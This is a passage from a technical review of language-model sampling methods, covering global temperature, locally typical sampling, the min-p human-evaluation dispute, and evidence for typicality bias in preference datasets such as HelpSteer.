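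The two methods can give different results. Suppose a text is equally likely to begin with A or B, and each has two possible endings. The complete texts beginning with A have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and those beginning with B have probabilities of 0.25 each. Ordinary temperature leaves A and B equally likely at any setting, because it adjusts the first choice without regard to what follows. A global temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the complete texts. This gives the texts beginning with A a total weight of 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17, and those beginning with B a total of 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. A's share rises to 58 percent because it leads to the most probable text.

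Nobody can list every possible text to compute these shares exactly, so the method generates ordinary samples and throws most of them away. To avoid the likelihood trap, it rejects any text above the peak at −58.09. It keeps each remaining text $x$ with probability

$$\left(\frac{p(x)}{\alpha}\right)^{1/t - 1}$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability of a text exactly at the cutoff. At a global temperature of 0.5, a text ten times less probable than the cutoff survives one time in ten.

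This method consistently did worse than every other sampler, though it should have done well if likelihood tracked quality everywhere below the peak. Like the matched pairs, this result suggests that token-by-token samplers have an advantage that total likelihood doesn't capture.

Zhang and colleagues found another likely cause, which is that the same log-likelihood means different things for different prompts. A prompt that allows many good continuations leaves little probability for each. For some prompts almost no samples exceeded the cutoff, but for others nearly half did, and discarding them left the worse ones. The paper's estimate that the cutoff removes less than 0.5 percent of the probability therefore can't hold for every prompt. A separate cutoff for each prompt might have worked better, but the researchers left that for later work. The problem also affects their original curve,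 which combined ratings from different prompts on one likelihood scale.

### Information at the expected rate

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, proposed an explanation for why ratings rise and then fall. In information theory, the information in a text is its negative log-likelihood, so surprising text carries more of it. A model's entropy is the average information in its own samples. Their "expected information hypothesis" is that text $y$ seems human-like when its information is close to this average:

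$$\left|-\log q(y) - H(q)\right| < \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the model's distribution and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin. Text with much less information is dull, and text with much more is hard to follow.

The researchers tested this on stories from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and news summaries from BART. They generated text with greedy search, beam search, top-k, top-p and several other methods. Five crowdworkers rated each text from 0 to 7, with 200 examples per method and task. Texts whose information was within one standard deviation of the model's entropy received significantly higher average ratings than other texts. For stories, the researchers also reproduced the rise and fall in ratings that Zhang and colleagues had found.

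The evidence mainly covers the predictable side of the peak. Fewer than 5 percent of the rated texts had information content above the range, because most of the decoding methods favor probable text. The study therefore shows that overly predictable text gets low ratings, but its claim about overly surprising text depends on earlier observations. Raters judged the stories on fluency and naturalness, which meant whether the text seemed to be "natural English text". A well-written but unusual story could lose points for naturalness, so that rating partly measures typicality, as in the HUSE study.

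The hypothesis also doesn't fit the first curve very well. Unadjusted samples in Holtzman and colleagues' study averaged about 3.1 nats per token, while Zhang and colleagues' ratings peaked at 1.9, where text is much more predictable. The comparison is rough because the passages differed in length. Even without that comparison, Zhang and colleagues' raters liked unadjusted samples least, and most of these have close to the expected amount of information by definition, so having that amount is not enough to make a text good.

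### Locally typical sampling

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, acknowledge this problem and attribute it to imperfections in the models. Their remedy is to apply the condition to every token instead of to the text as a whole. A text is locally typical if each token $y_t$ satisfies

$$\left|\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + H_t\right| < \varepsilon$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's distribution for the next token. This definition of "typical" differs from the usual one in this field, since a locally typical token need not be a probable one. Where the model is nearly certain, the most probable token qualifies. Where many tokens are plausible, the most probable one can be too predictable to qualify.

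The sampling algorithm approximates this condition. At each step, it computes $H_t$ and ranks the tokens by how close their negative log-probabilities are to $H_t$. It keeps tokens, closest first, until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, then draws from them as top-p sampling does.

Suppose the text so far is "I enjoy eating", and the model gives "pizza" a 40 percent chance and thirty other foods 2 percent each. The entropy is 2.7 nats. "Pizza" has a negative log-probability of 0.9 and each of the other foods has 3.9, so the other foods are closer to the entropy. With a probability threshold of 0.2, locally typical sampling keeps ten of them and excludes "pizza", while top-p sampling keeps only "pizza". With a threshold of 0.95, both methods keep "pizza" and most or all of the other foods.

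Crowdworkers rated 200 texts per setting and task on a scale from 1 to 5. They judged stories on fluency, coherence and interestingness, and summaries on fluency and relevance. The average scores were as follows.

| Source of text | Stories (GPT-2 Large) | News summaries (BART) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.12 | 4.31 |
| Beam search, beam of 5 | not tested | 4.35 |
| Unadjusted sampling | 4.13 | 4.29 |
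| Temperature 0.5 | 4.13 | 4.25 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 4.13 | 4.31 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4.13 | 4.26 |
| Locally typical, total 0.2 | 4.15 | 4.27 |
| Locally typical, total 0.95 | 4.13 | 4.32 |

Locally typical sampling had the highest score for stories, but its lead of 0.02 is no larger than the standard error of each average. For summaries, beam search led by 0.03, which is also within the error. These ratings don't show that any of the samplers is better than the others. (Small differences in ratings were also at issue in the later dispute over min-p, another sampler.)

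The ratings may not show that the samplers are equally good either. Unadjusted sampling scored slightly above human stories, although Zhang and colleagues' raters had put it last by a wide margin. The paper's example of an unadjusted story includes the phrase "sadistic rec thunking of time stopping magic circle". Fine-tuning on stories may have improved the model's unadjusted output, but the raters may also have given high marks to nearly everything. The temperature results also need some caution, because the stories' reported perplexity was about the same at temperature 0.5 as at 1 (25.3 and 25.7), when the lower temperature should have made the text more predictable.

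The samplers differed more clearly on automatic measures. On a measure of repetition, where lower scores mean less repetition, human stories scored 0.28, locally typical sampling 0.30 or 0.31, and top-k 0.35. But the locally typical setting with the highest story rating had the lowest MAUVE score for similarity to human writing, 0.78, against 0.88 to 0.96 for the others. Here too, ratings of single texts did not reveal that the set as a whole differed from human writing.

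### Newer and instruction-tuned models

No known study has repeated the likelihood curve measurement with human raters on an instruction-tuned model. The closest studies use answer keys or reward models instead.

In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested whether log-probability could separate right from wrong answers to mathematical and common-sense questions. They accepted answers above a threshold and rejected the rest. The rule's accuracy rose quickly as the threshold increased to about −2.5, changed little after that, and fell above −1 because the rule rejected many correct answers. This decline is not a likelihood trap, since it doesn't show that the most probable answers were worse, but it supports the researchers' advice to treat probability as a minimum requirement instead of something to maximize.

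In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) generated answers from a preference-tuned version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using 25 combinations of sampler and temperature. They compared each answer's reward model score with its summed log-likelihood under the model before preference tuning. The correlation was 0.38 across individual answers but −0.93 across whole batches, so batches with higher average likelihood tended to have lower average reward.

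The reversal follows from the exact solution for preference tuning given earlier. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In a large batch of samples from the tuned model, the average of the left side settles near a fixed value. If the average likelihood under the starting model is higher than usual, the average reward must then be lower. This can happen even if more probable answers tend to be better individually. In the experiment, higher temperatures produced batches with lower likelihood and higher reward.

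The batch result's 50,000 data points are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones, because Tan and colleagues made them by resampling the 25 original batches. Likelihood was also summed over each answer, so longer answers counted as less probable. If the reward model favored long answers, length alone could explain part of the trade-off. Still, the result suggests that a link between likelihood and quality across texts may not hold across samplers.

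*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) comes closest to a new measurement of the curve. In it, 28 open-weight models, including base and instruction-tuned versions, continued published stories one sentence at a time. Sui measured how unlikely each model's sentence and the original author's were under that model. A reward model trained on expert preferences then scored the writing.

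More surprising text scored slightly higher, with average correlations of 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for model sentences. In about a third of the combinations of model and dataset, scores rose and then fell as surprise increased, peaking at about 2 standard deviations above average surprise for human text and 1.5 for model text. This curve explained only a little of the variation in scores beyond what a straight line explained, less than 1 percent. Most of the instruction-tuned models wrote text more predictable than the text at these peaks, which would put them on the side of Zhang and colleagues' curve where greater likelihood goes with lower quality.

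The study is less informative about very surprising text. The software returned log-probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so Sui gave any other token in the human text a fixed value just below the lowest one returned. An unusual word and a nearly impossible one could therefore count as equally surprising.

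## The dispute over human ratings of min-p sampling

Human raters barely distinguished locally typical sampling from older methods, but they seemed to favor a newer sampler called min-p. *Turning Up the Heat*, by Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, reported that people rated stories written with min-p higher for quality and diversity than stories written with top-p. The paper earned an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Critics then reanalyzed the ratings and concluded that min-p showed no reliable advantage.

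Min-p keeps a token only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's:

$$p(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \cdot \max_u p(u)$$

Min-p then samples from the remaining tokens, as top-p does. The usual values of $p_{\text{base}}$ are 0.05 and 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues designed the method for high temperatures and illustrated it with two incomplete sentences at temperature 3. One explains what is dispersed to form a rainbow, and the next word is almost certainly "light". The other begins "The battle that ensued", which many words could follow.

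| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 3 | Temperature 3, then top-p at 0.9 | Temperature 3, then min-p at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow: "light" | 98.3% | 34.4% | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| Rainbow: "sunlight" | 1.3% | 8.1% | 9.0% | 19.1% |
| Rainbow: "water" | 0.1% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Battle: "was" | 70.3% | 11.9% | 13.1% | 18.5% |
| Battle: "lasted" | 9.5% | 6.1% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| Battle: "seemed" | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |

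In the rainbow sentence, temperature 3 lowers the probability of "light" to 34.4 percent and spreads the rest over other words. Top-p must keep many of them to reach its 90 percent threshold. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", because its cutoff is a tenth of the top token's probability, or about 3.4 percent. In the battle sentence, the top token has just 11.9 percent, so the cutoff drops to about 1.2 percent and min-p keeps many more words.

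### The first human study

Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 3 70B respond to the prompt "Write me a creative story?" using plain sampling (no cutoff), top-p and min-p. They used temperatures 1, 2 and 3, each with a "low diversity" and a "high diversity" cutoff. For each of the six conditions, participants read three short samples per sampler, or 54 passages in all, in about half an hour. Participants scored each set of three from 1 to 10 for both quality and diversity. They were fluent English speakers who used chatbots at least several times a week, and 54 of the 70 passed the attention checks.

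The paper concluded that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings", citing a statistically significant paired t-test. These are the average scores, including those for plain sampling, which the first version left out.

| Sampler | Quality at temperatures 1, 2, 3 | Diversity at temperatures 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (high-diversity sections) | 7.96, 7.85, 6.83 | 7.66, 7.57, 7.43 |
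| Top-p, 0.9 | 7.67, 7.75, 7.11 | 7.04, 7.66, 7.49 |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 8.02, 7.98, 7.57 | 7.74, 7.96, 7.66 |
| Plain (low-diversity sections) | 7.55, 7.76, 6.75 | 7.08, 7.66, 7.04 |
| Top-p, 0.1 | 5.96, 5.43, 5.75 | 2.40, 1.83, 2.25 |
| Min-p, 0.2 | 7.06, 7.62, 7.74 | 5.83, 6.91, 7.60 |

### The reanalysis

According to Schaeffer's (2025) blog post *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, the criticism began with a Stanford doctoral student who spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to suspect that selective reporting could make any sampler look best. In a paper with the same title, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) examined the public rating data and found that a third of the scores, those for plain sampling, were missing from the published analysis.

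They also found that the t-test had pooled every setting, so it could show that min-p scored higher on average, but not that it did so in each setting. In the table above, min-p leads top-p by an average of 1.78 points, but the lead is 3.19 points in the low-diversity settings and only 0.37 in the high-diversity ones. In the low-diversity settings, top-p had a threshold of 0.1, which leaves a single token whenever the most probable one has at least a 10 percent chance. This is close to greedy decoding, and raters saw three stories that hardly differed. Nguyen and colleagues later called these settings "quite experimental" and dropped that threshold from their next study. Averaged over all settings, min-p leads plain sampling by 0.05 points on the ten-point scale.

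Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the high-diversity settings separately. They ran 12 one-sided tests, one for each combination of two measures, three temperatures and two rival samplers. Min-p was significantly better in five of them at the 0.05 level. Some of the 12 tests may pass by chance, so the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by 12. After that correction, only min-p's advantage in quality over plain sampling at temperature 3 remained significant. If "consistently" means that every test should pass, the claim fails by a wide margin, since the largest p-value was 0.378.

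The reanalysis doesn't prove that the samplers are equal. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, by 0.06 to 0.74 points. With about 50 raters and scores this variable, a true gap must be at least about 0.4 to 0.7 points for a test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Several of min-p's leads were smaller than that, so they could be real differences that the test missed.

In both analyses, a more basic problem is that all participants read the same stories. Each score therefore depends on three particular stories as much as on the sampler that produced them. Plain sampling has no cutoff and should behave identically in the low- and high-diversity sections, but at temperature 1 its scores differed between them by 0.41 points for quality and 0.58 for diversity. These differences give a rough idea of how much the choice of stories matters, and most of min-p's leads are no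 larger. Adding stories would reduce this problem much more than adding raters would.

Participants also wrote comments on which sampler they liked. The original paper reported that participants often found min-p's stories more coherent and creative. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the comments by hand and counted more participants who preferred plain sampling than min-p, and only slightly more who preferred min-p than top-p.

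### Temperature before or after the cutoff

Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding the missing scores to their paper and running a second study. They gave two reasons for the small differences in the first study. Raters had overlooked broken text, giving 7 or 8 out of 10 to a plain-sampling passage that contained "water cascader down massive cavern". The software, Hugging Face Transformers, had also applied the cutoff before the temperature, the reverse of what the researchers had intended.

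The order makes a large difference. If the cutoff comes first in the rainbow sentence, top-p and min-p both keep only "light", and no temperature can change the result. If temperature 3 comes first, "light" has a 38 percent chance under top-p and an 81 percent chance under min-p. In general, a temperature of $t$ raises the ratio between two probabilities to the power $1/t$. Min-p applied afterward therefore keeps a token if its original probability satisfies

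$$\frac{p(v)}{\max_u p(u)} \ge p_{\text{base}}^{\,t}$$

With $p_{\text{base}}$ at 0.05, if temperature is applied before the min-p cutoff, a token needs at least one twentieth of the top token's original probability at temperature 1, but only one eight-thousandth at temperature 3. If the cutoff comes first, the requirement stays at one twentieth. "Min-p at temperature 3" can therefore refer to two very different samplers, and according to Nguyen and colleagues, the first study tested the stricter one.

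The order cannot explain everything, though. Plain sampling has no cutoff, yet its quality score at temperature 3 fell from about 6.8 in the first study to 1.0 in the second. Longer stories and stricter instructions may account for part of the drop. The first study's software may also have applied a default cutoff that the paper doesn't mention.

### The second human study

For the second study, Nguyen and colleagues switched to vLLM, software that applies temperature first. They recruited people experienced in judging AI text, gave them 45 minutes instead of 30, and told them to read closely and penalize incoherence. Participants read one complete story for each setting instead of three short samples. The published averages and standard errors are consistent with 30 raters.

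| Sampler | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (rated twice) | 7.43, 7.20 | 1.03, 1.30 | 1.03, 1.00 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 6.67 | 7.37 | 1.23 |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 7.20 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 7.57 | 7.50 | 5.80 |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 7.33 | 6.03 | 1.27 |

Nguyen and colleagues point to temperature 3, where min-p at 0.1 scored 5.80 while raters scored text from top-p and plain sampling near the bottom of the scale. They take this to confirm that min-p stays coherent at temperatures where other methods fail. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p clearly outscores the other samplers only in conditions where its own scores are lower than elsewhere. A user who wants good stories can choose temperature 1, where the samplers score about the same.

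The two sides make different comparisons. When all the samplers used the same high temperature, min-p was rated much higher than the others. When each used its best temperature, min-p scored 7.57, plain sampling 7.43 and top-p 7.37, with a standard error of 0.2 to 0.3 on each average. The second comparison is more useful for choosing a sampler, because users don't have to set the temperature to 3.

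Even the large differences in score are between single stories. Top-p at temperature 2 scored 7.37 with a threshold of 0.9 and 1.37 with a threshold of 0.95. Quality may really drop sharply between those thresholds, or the low-scoring story may have gone wrong early and stayed that way.

### What high temperature did to novelty and coherence

A high temperature might be worth some loss of quality if it made the stories more varied. The second study can't show whether it did, because raters saw only one story per setting. Its diversity scores mostly match the quality scores. Plain sampling at temperature 3 received about 1 out of 10 for diversity, even though its text is nearly random and would have almost nothing in common from one run to the next.

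The published diversity score of 7.80 for min-p at temperature 2 with $p_{\text{base}}$ at 0.05 doesn't fit this pattern, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the public data give 5.80. The published score would be the highest for diversity in the study and would support the idea that min-p makes high temperatures worthwhile. With the correction, quality and diversity scores differ by at most about 0.7 points in each of the 18 conditions.

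The first study is more informative here because raters saw three samples together. However, its diversity scale ran from "Uninteresting" to "Diverse", which mixed variety with interest. Raters clearly noticed repetition, giving near-greedy top-p about 2 out of 10 for diversity. They also gave it the lowest quality scores, even though its text should have been the most predictable. Hashimoto and colleagues' raters, who judged one headline at a time, showed no such dislike of a lower temperature. Seeing the repetition may have lowered the quality ratings, but the repeated story may also have been weak.

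Raising the temperature of plain sampling from 1 to 3 lowered rated quality from 7.96 to 6.83 but changed rated diversity little, from 7.66 to 7.43. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn et al., 2024) had already reported that temperature was only weakly linked to novelty and more strongly linked to incoherence.

These results provide little evidence about typicality bias, because at a high temperature min-p produces text that is both more predictable and more coherent than text from plain sampling, and neither study compared the samplers at equal entropy.

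### Unequal tuning

Nguyen and colleagues also used a model to compare stories, and tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p and ten times as many as for plain sampling. Trying more settings gives a sampler more chances to score well by luck. The win rates in that test had a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. If ten settings were equally good, the highest score among them would average 2.9 points above their true win rate, while a sampler tried at only one setting would get no such boost. At temperature 1, the published scores were 52.0 percent for min-p and 50.1 percent for top-p, a gap of 1.9 points, which is smaller than that boost. Min-p's best setting, at temperature 1.5, scored 56.5 percent, but a second run with a different random seed scored 52.9 percent.

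To remove this advantage, Schaeffer and colleagues tested nine models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of each model, with 31 temperatures and up to six cutoffs per sampler. They then drew the same number of settings at random for every sampler and compared the best scores, which were about the same. When Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the tests with a different format, and min-p did better on two of 12 models. These results support the explanation that tuning created min-p's apparent advantage, but they can't show that readers would find the samplers' stories equally good, because the tests measured correct answers instead of human ratings.

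### Work since the reanalysis

*Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* (Schaeffer, 2026) gives one side's account of what followed. Conferences rejected the reanalysis more than once, and one referred it for an ethics review, while other researchers continued to build on min-p. *Artificial Hivemind*, an award-winning 2025 paper on the sameness of AI output, used min-p to try to increase diversity. It found that 81 percent of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7 and concluded that the remedy had to come from training. Schaeffer objects that no one had shown that min-p increases diversity.

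The way min-p works supports this objection. At a fixed temperature, any cutoff makes the choice of token more predictable, so min-p can add variety only if it lets people use a higher temperature than they otherwise would. Its failure to fix repetitive output is therefore weak evidence about what other samplers could do.

According to Schaeffer, a 2026 paper on another new sampler, p-less sampling, repeated some of the same mistakes. Its human study compared p-less sampling at temperature 2 with default sampling at temperature 1, so a difference in ratings could come from the sampler, the temperature or both. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) uses a cutoff that keeps the same tokens at every temperature, so it doesn't matter whether temperature scaling or truncation comes first. The paper reports better text in human evaluation, but it emphasizes extreme temperatures, so a comparison of each sampler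 at its best settings would again be needed.

In *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) explain why such comparisons require so much data. Top-p and min-p both keep the most probable tokens down to some cutoff, so at each step one sampler's list contains the other's. An experimenter can therefore make both produce the same text until one draws a token the other excludes. In a test with a small Qwen3 model on math problems, the outputs of top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05 diverged within 256 tokens in 73 percent of runs and within 1,024 tokens in about 94 percent. But accuracy barely differed within the pairs of samplers for which the researchers measured it.

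Detecting a one-point difference in accuracy would take an estimated 8 to 32 answers per question on three of the benchmarks, and about 210 on the fourth, a small set of competition problems. Khanbayov and Kurban used no human raters, and the figures don't carry over directly to ten-point ratings of stories. Still, they give some sense of how little researchers can learn from one or three stories per setting about samplers that perform almost equally well.

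## Evidence of a typicality bias in preference data

The rating studies so far compared samplers using at most a few hundred texts per setting. The preference datasets that developers use to tune models contain many thousands of judgments, enough to detect a much weaker tendency. In October 2025, Zhang, Yu and colleagues looked in several of these datasets for typicality bias, the tendency to prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. Their paper, which later appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, mainly proposes asking a model for several answers with their probabilities. The method is based on the claim that typicality bias makes tuned models repetitive.

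The researchers based this hypothesis on four ideas from psychology: the mere-exposure effect, processing fluency, the availability heuristic and schema congruity theory. The availability heuristic is people's tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. Schema congruity theory predicts that people accept information less critically when it fits what they already believe. These ideas make the hypothesis plausible, but they don't show that annotators have such a bias or how strong it is.

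### A model of a biased rater

Zhang and colleagues write the reward implied by raters' choices as

$$r = r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well answer $y$ does the task in prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a base model gives the answer, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is zero, raters respond only to how good the answer is. If $\alpha$ is positive, they give extra credit for predictable wording.

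The noise term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and drops out of the difference between their scores:

$$r_A - r_B = \left(r_{\text{true},A} - r_{\text{true},B}\right) + \alpha\left(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)\right)$$

The formula has one term for how well an answer did the task and another for how predictable it was, but none for length, tone or formatting. If raters like long answers, and long answers are also more predictable, the estimate of $\alpha$ will include some of that preference for length unless the measure of quality already accounts for it.

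### The HelpSteer regression

Estimating $\alpha$ requires a measure of quality that is separate from overall preference, which most preference datasets lack. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that has one. Researchers at Nvidia had a 43-billion-parameter model write four answers to each of 10,459 prompts. About 200 annotators in the United States scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, instead of choosing between two answers. After quality checks, 37,120 rated answers remained.

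Zhang and colleagues used the correctness score for $r_{\text{true}}$ and the helpfulness score for $r$. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, then computed each answer's per-token log-likelihood, $\bar{\ell}$, under two base models. For these pairs the quality term vanishes, so the researchers could estimate $\alpha$ from

$$P(\text{A rated more helpful than B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\bar{\ell}_A - \bar{\ell}_B)}}$$

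They also fitted a second version to all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as an additional term.

| Base model | Pairs | α (standard error) | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Change in win probability, −1 to +1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874 tied on correctness | 0.57 (0.07) | 1.42 | +17 points |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874 tied on correctness | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.47 | +19 points |
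| Llama 3.1 405B | All 28,283, adjusted | 0.46 (0.05) | 1.80 | +28 points |
| GLM 4.5 | All 28,283, adjusted | 0.49 (0.05) | 1.83 | +29 points |

An $\alpha$ of 0.57 means that an advantage of one nat per token adds 0.57 Bradley–Terry points, so the more predictable answer would win 64 percent of the time. Most tied pairs differ by less than one nat per token. Dividing the log odds ratio by $\alpha$ gives a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats per token, roughly the difference between a perplexity of 5 and one of 9.

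The rise of 17 to 19 points in win rate spans two standard deviations, but the paper's text places it next to the odds ratio for one, which makes the effect look twice as large as it is. Under Llama, an answer wins about 41 percent of the time when it is one standard deviation less typical than its rival and about 59 percent when it is one standard deviation more typical. A lead of one standard deviation therefore adds about 9 points over an even match.

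If the differences follow a bell curve, the more typical answer would win about 57 percent of the tied pairs overall. The Decoder's *Verbalized sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses* reported that raters "almost always" picked the likelier answer, a much stronger preference than the regression shows.

The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values below $10^{-14}$. The agreement between the two base models shows only that the result doesn't depend on one model's estimates of how predictable the text is. It is not a replication, because the answers and ratings were the same for both models.

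The pairs tied on correctness also seem to be a selected group. Four answers to each of about 9,000 prompts would make more than 50,000 pairs, nearly twice as many as the larger analysis used. The regression requires one answer in each pair to score higher on helpfulness, so it presumably left out pairs with equal helpfulness scores. If so, $\alpha$ shows which answer raters favored when they gave two equally correct answers different helpfulness scores, but not how often they did so. Raters who usually gave both answers the same score could still produce an $\alpha$ of 0.57.

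When all pairs are included, $\alpha$ is smaller but the odds ratio is larger, because a standard deviation is now about 1.3 nats per token instead of 0.6. Pairs that differ in correctness therefore also differ much more in log-likelihood. This doesn't show which answer in such a pair is more predictable, but it suggests that log-likelihood and quality are related in this dataset.

### Preferred answers in four more datasets

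Zhang and colleagues then ran a simpler check on four other datasets. They drew 2,500 pairs from each and counted how often a base model gave the preferred answer the higher likelihood. If preference and likelihood were unrelated, the rate would be about 50 percent.

| Base model | TL;DR (human labels) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4 labels) | HelpSteer2 (human labels) | Skywork (mixed labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
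| Gemma 3 4B | 52.4% | 57.5% | 57.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 51.6% | 59.0% | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2% | 58.0% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.3% | 60.2% | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.4% | 59.5% | 59.8% | 59.6% |

The paper describes the rates as consistently 4 to 12 points above chance, which is true of 18 of the 20. The other two, 51.6 and 52.4 percent, come from TL;DR, a dataset of text summaries. With 2,500 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2 points on either side. The interval for 51.6 percent runs from 49.6 to 53.6 and includes chance, while the interval for 52.4 percent starts at 50.4 and narrowly excludes it.

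The paper attributes the pattern to human annotators, but UltraFeedback was labeled by GPT-4, and Skywork combines several kinds of label. Only TL;DR and HelpSteer2 are direct evidence about people, and their rates are quite different. Averaged over the five base models, the rate is about 54 percent for TL;DR and 59 percent for HelpSteer2.

These rates also don't control for quality. The researchers say they couldn't repeat the regression because most of the datasets lack separate labels for correctness and helpfulness. But HelpSteer2 has both (Wang, Dong and colleagues, *HelpSteer2*, 2024). At least three annotators scored each answer, compared with one in the original HelpSteer. Repeating the regression on this dataset would be a natural next step, since its ratings are more reliable and its answers come from a wider range of models. No known study has done this.

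In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, so raters' preferences are very close to their judgments of correctness. Base models learn facts as well as phrasing, and should tend to give a true answer a higher probability than a false one. Preferred answers may therefore have a higher probability under a base model mainly because they are more often correct.

An anonymous version of the paper, which Zhang and colleagues submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, describes the same percentages as the rate at which base models agree with the preference labels. It concludes that the models absorbed human-like preferences before any preference tuning. The October 2025 version calls the percentages a "typicality bias rate". They measure only how often the models' rankings match the raters', so they can't show whether raters prefer predictable text or base models assign higher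 probability to good text.

The trend with model size is also inconclusive. Within the Gemma and Llama families, the larger model's average rate is about 1 to 2 points higher. Larger models may better predict what people find familiar, as the typicality explanation requires, but they may also be better at recognizing correct answers. Qwen3 4B, one of the smallest models tested, has the highest rates on two of the datasets.

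### Length, coherence and source documents

The HelpSteer regression is stronger evidence because it holds the correctness score fixed, but something else that raters reasonably value might still make the more predictable answer look more helpful.

Length is an obvious possible confounder. The first few tokens of an answer are hard to predict because it could open in many ways, while later tokens have more context to go on. Suppose each of the first five tokens has a surprisal of 4 nats and every later token has a surprisal of 1. A 20-token answer then averages 1.75 nats per token, and a 200-token answer averages 1.08. The longer answer looks more typical by 0.67 nats, slightly more than a standard deviation in the tied pairs, even though its wording is no more familiar.

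Raters also tend to prefer longer answers. *HelpSteer2* reports a correlation of 0.20 between length in characters and helpfulness in the original HelpSteer data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews other studies that found longer answers over-represented among those annotators chose. If both patterns hold within the tied pairs, length raises the estimate of $\alpha$. Zhang and colleagues don't report including length in the regression, though it would be easy to add.

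There is some evidence that length doesn't fully explain the preference for likelier answers. In HelpSteer2, length has a correlation of only 0.08 with helpfulness, yet the preferred answer was the likelier one in 56 to 61 percent of pairs. This inference assumes that these percentages use per-token likelihood, which the paper doesn't specify. With summed likelihood, the shorter answer would usually count as likelier.

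Coherence is harder to separate from typicality. When Wang and colleagues created HelpSteer, they measured the coherence of their own system's answers by a base model's perplexity, counting lower perplexity as better. They checked this measure by testing whether the model could tell a text from a version with its parts shuffled. Llama 2 13B succeeded on 99.7 percent of legal texts and 98.5 percent of Reddit texts. The quantity that one research team interprets as rater bias is therefore very close to the one the other uses to measure quality.

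HelpSteer's coherence scores, which have a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, could help test whether differences in clarity explain the typicality effect. Correctness alone explains about 72.7 percent of the variance in helpfulness (the square of its correlation, 0.85), and all four attributes together explain 73.0 percent. Coherence adds very little once correctness is known, so it probably can't account for the whole typicality effect. However, a five-point score from one annotator is crude, and a base model may detect differences in clarity that affected the annotator's helpfulness score but were too small to change the coherence score.

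Another complication is that an answer's likelihood depends on the prompt. HelpSteer prompts average 2,492 characters, five times the length of the answers, and many include a document to summarize, rewrite or search. A summary that reuses the document's wording is easier to predict from the prompt than an invented figure. This is consistent with the loss-truncation study, in which unsupported headlines had lower likelihoods.

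A rater who favors answers that stick to the document will therefore tend to favor likely text, even without preferring familiar phrases. Comparing answers with equal correctness scores reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because two answers can each get a 3 while one stays closer to the source. A partial check would be to compute how likely each answer is without its prompt, which is closer to the psychological idea of familiarity. A strange sentence copied from the document would score much lower on this measure than a cliché.

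The emphasis on documents also limits how far the result extends to creative writing, where mode collapse is most troublesome. Raters checking a summary against its source may want predictable wording, while raters of jokes may want surprise. In Open Assistant, another preference dataset that Wang and colleagues analyzed, quality ratings correlated at 0.34 with creativity ratings and at −0.10 with humor ratings. The positive correlation with creativity gives no sign that annotators marked answers down for originality, though creative text isn't necessarily improbable.

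### Correctness as a measure of quality

HelpSteer defines correctness as including all the relevant facts without errors. This covers much of what matters in a summary, but it leaves out whether an answer is well organized, suits its reader or follows an instruction about format. It also leaves out nearly everything that matters in a joke. The definition of typicality bias requires the answers being compared to be equally good, and two answers with the same correctness score may not be.

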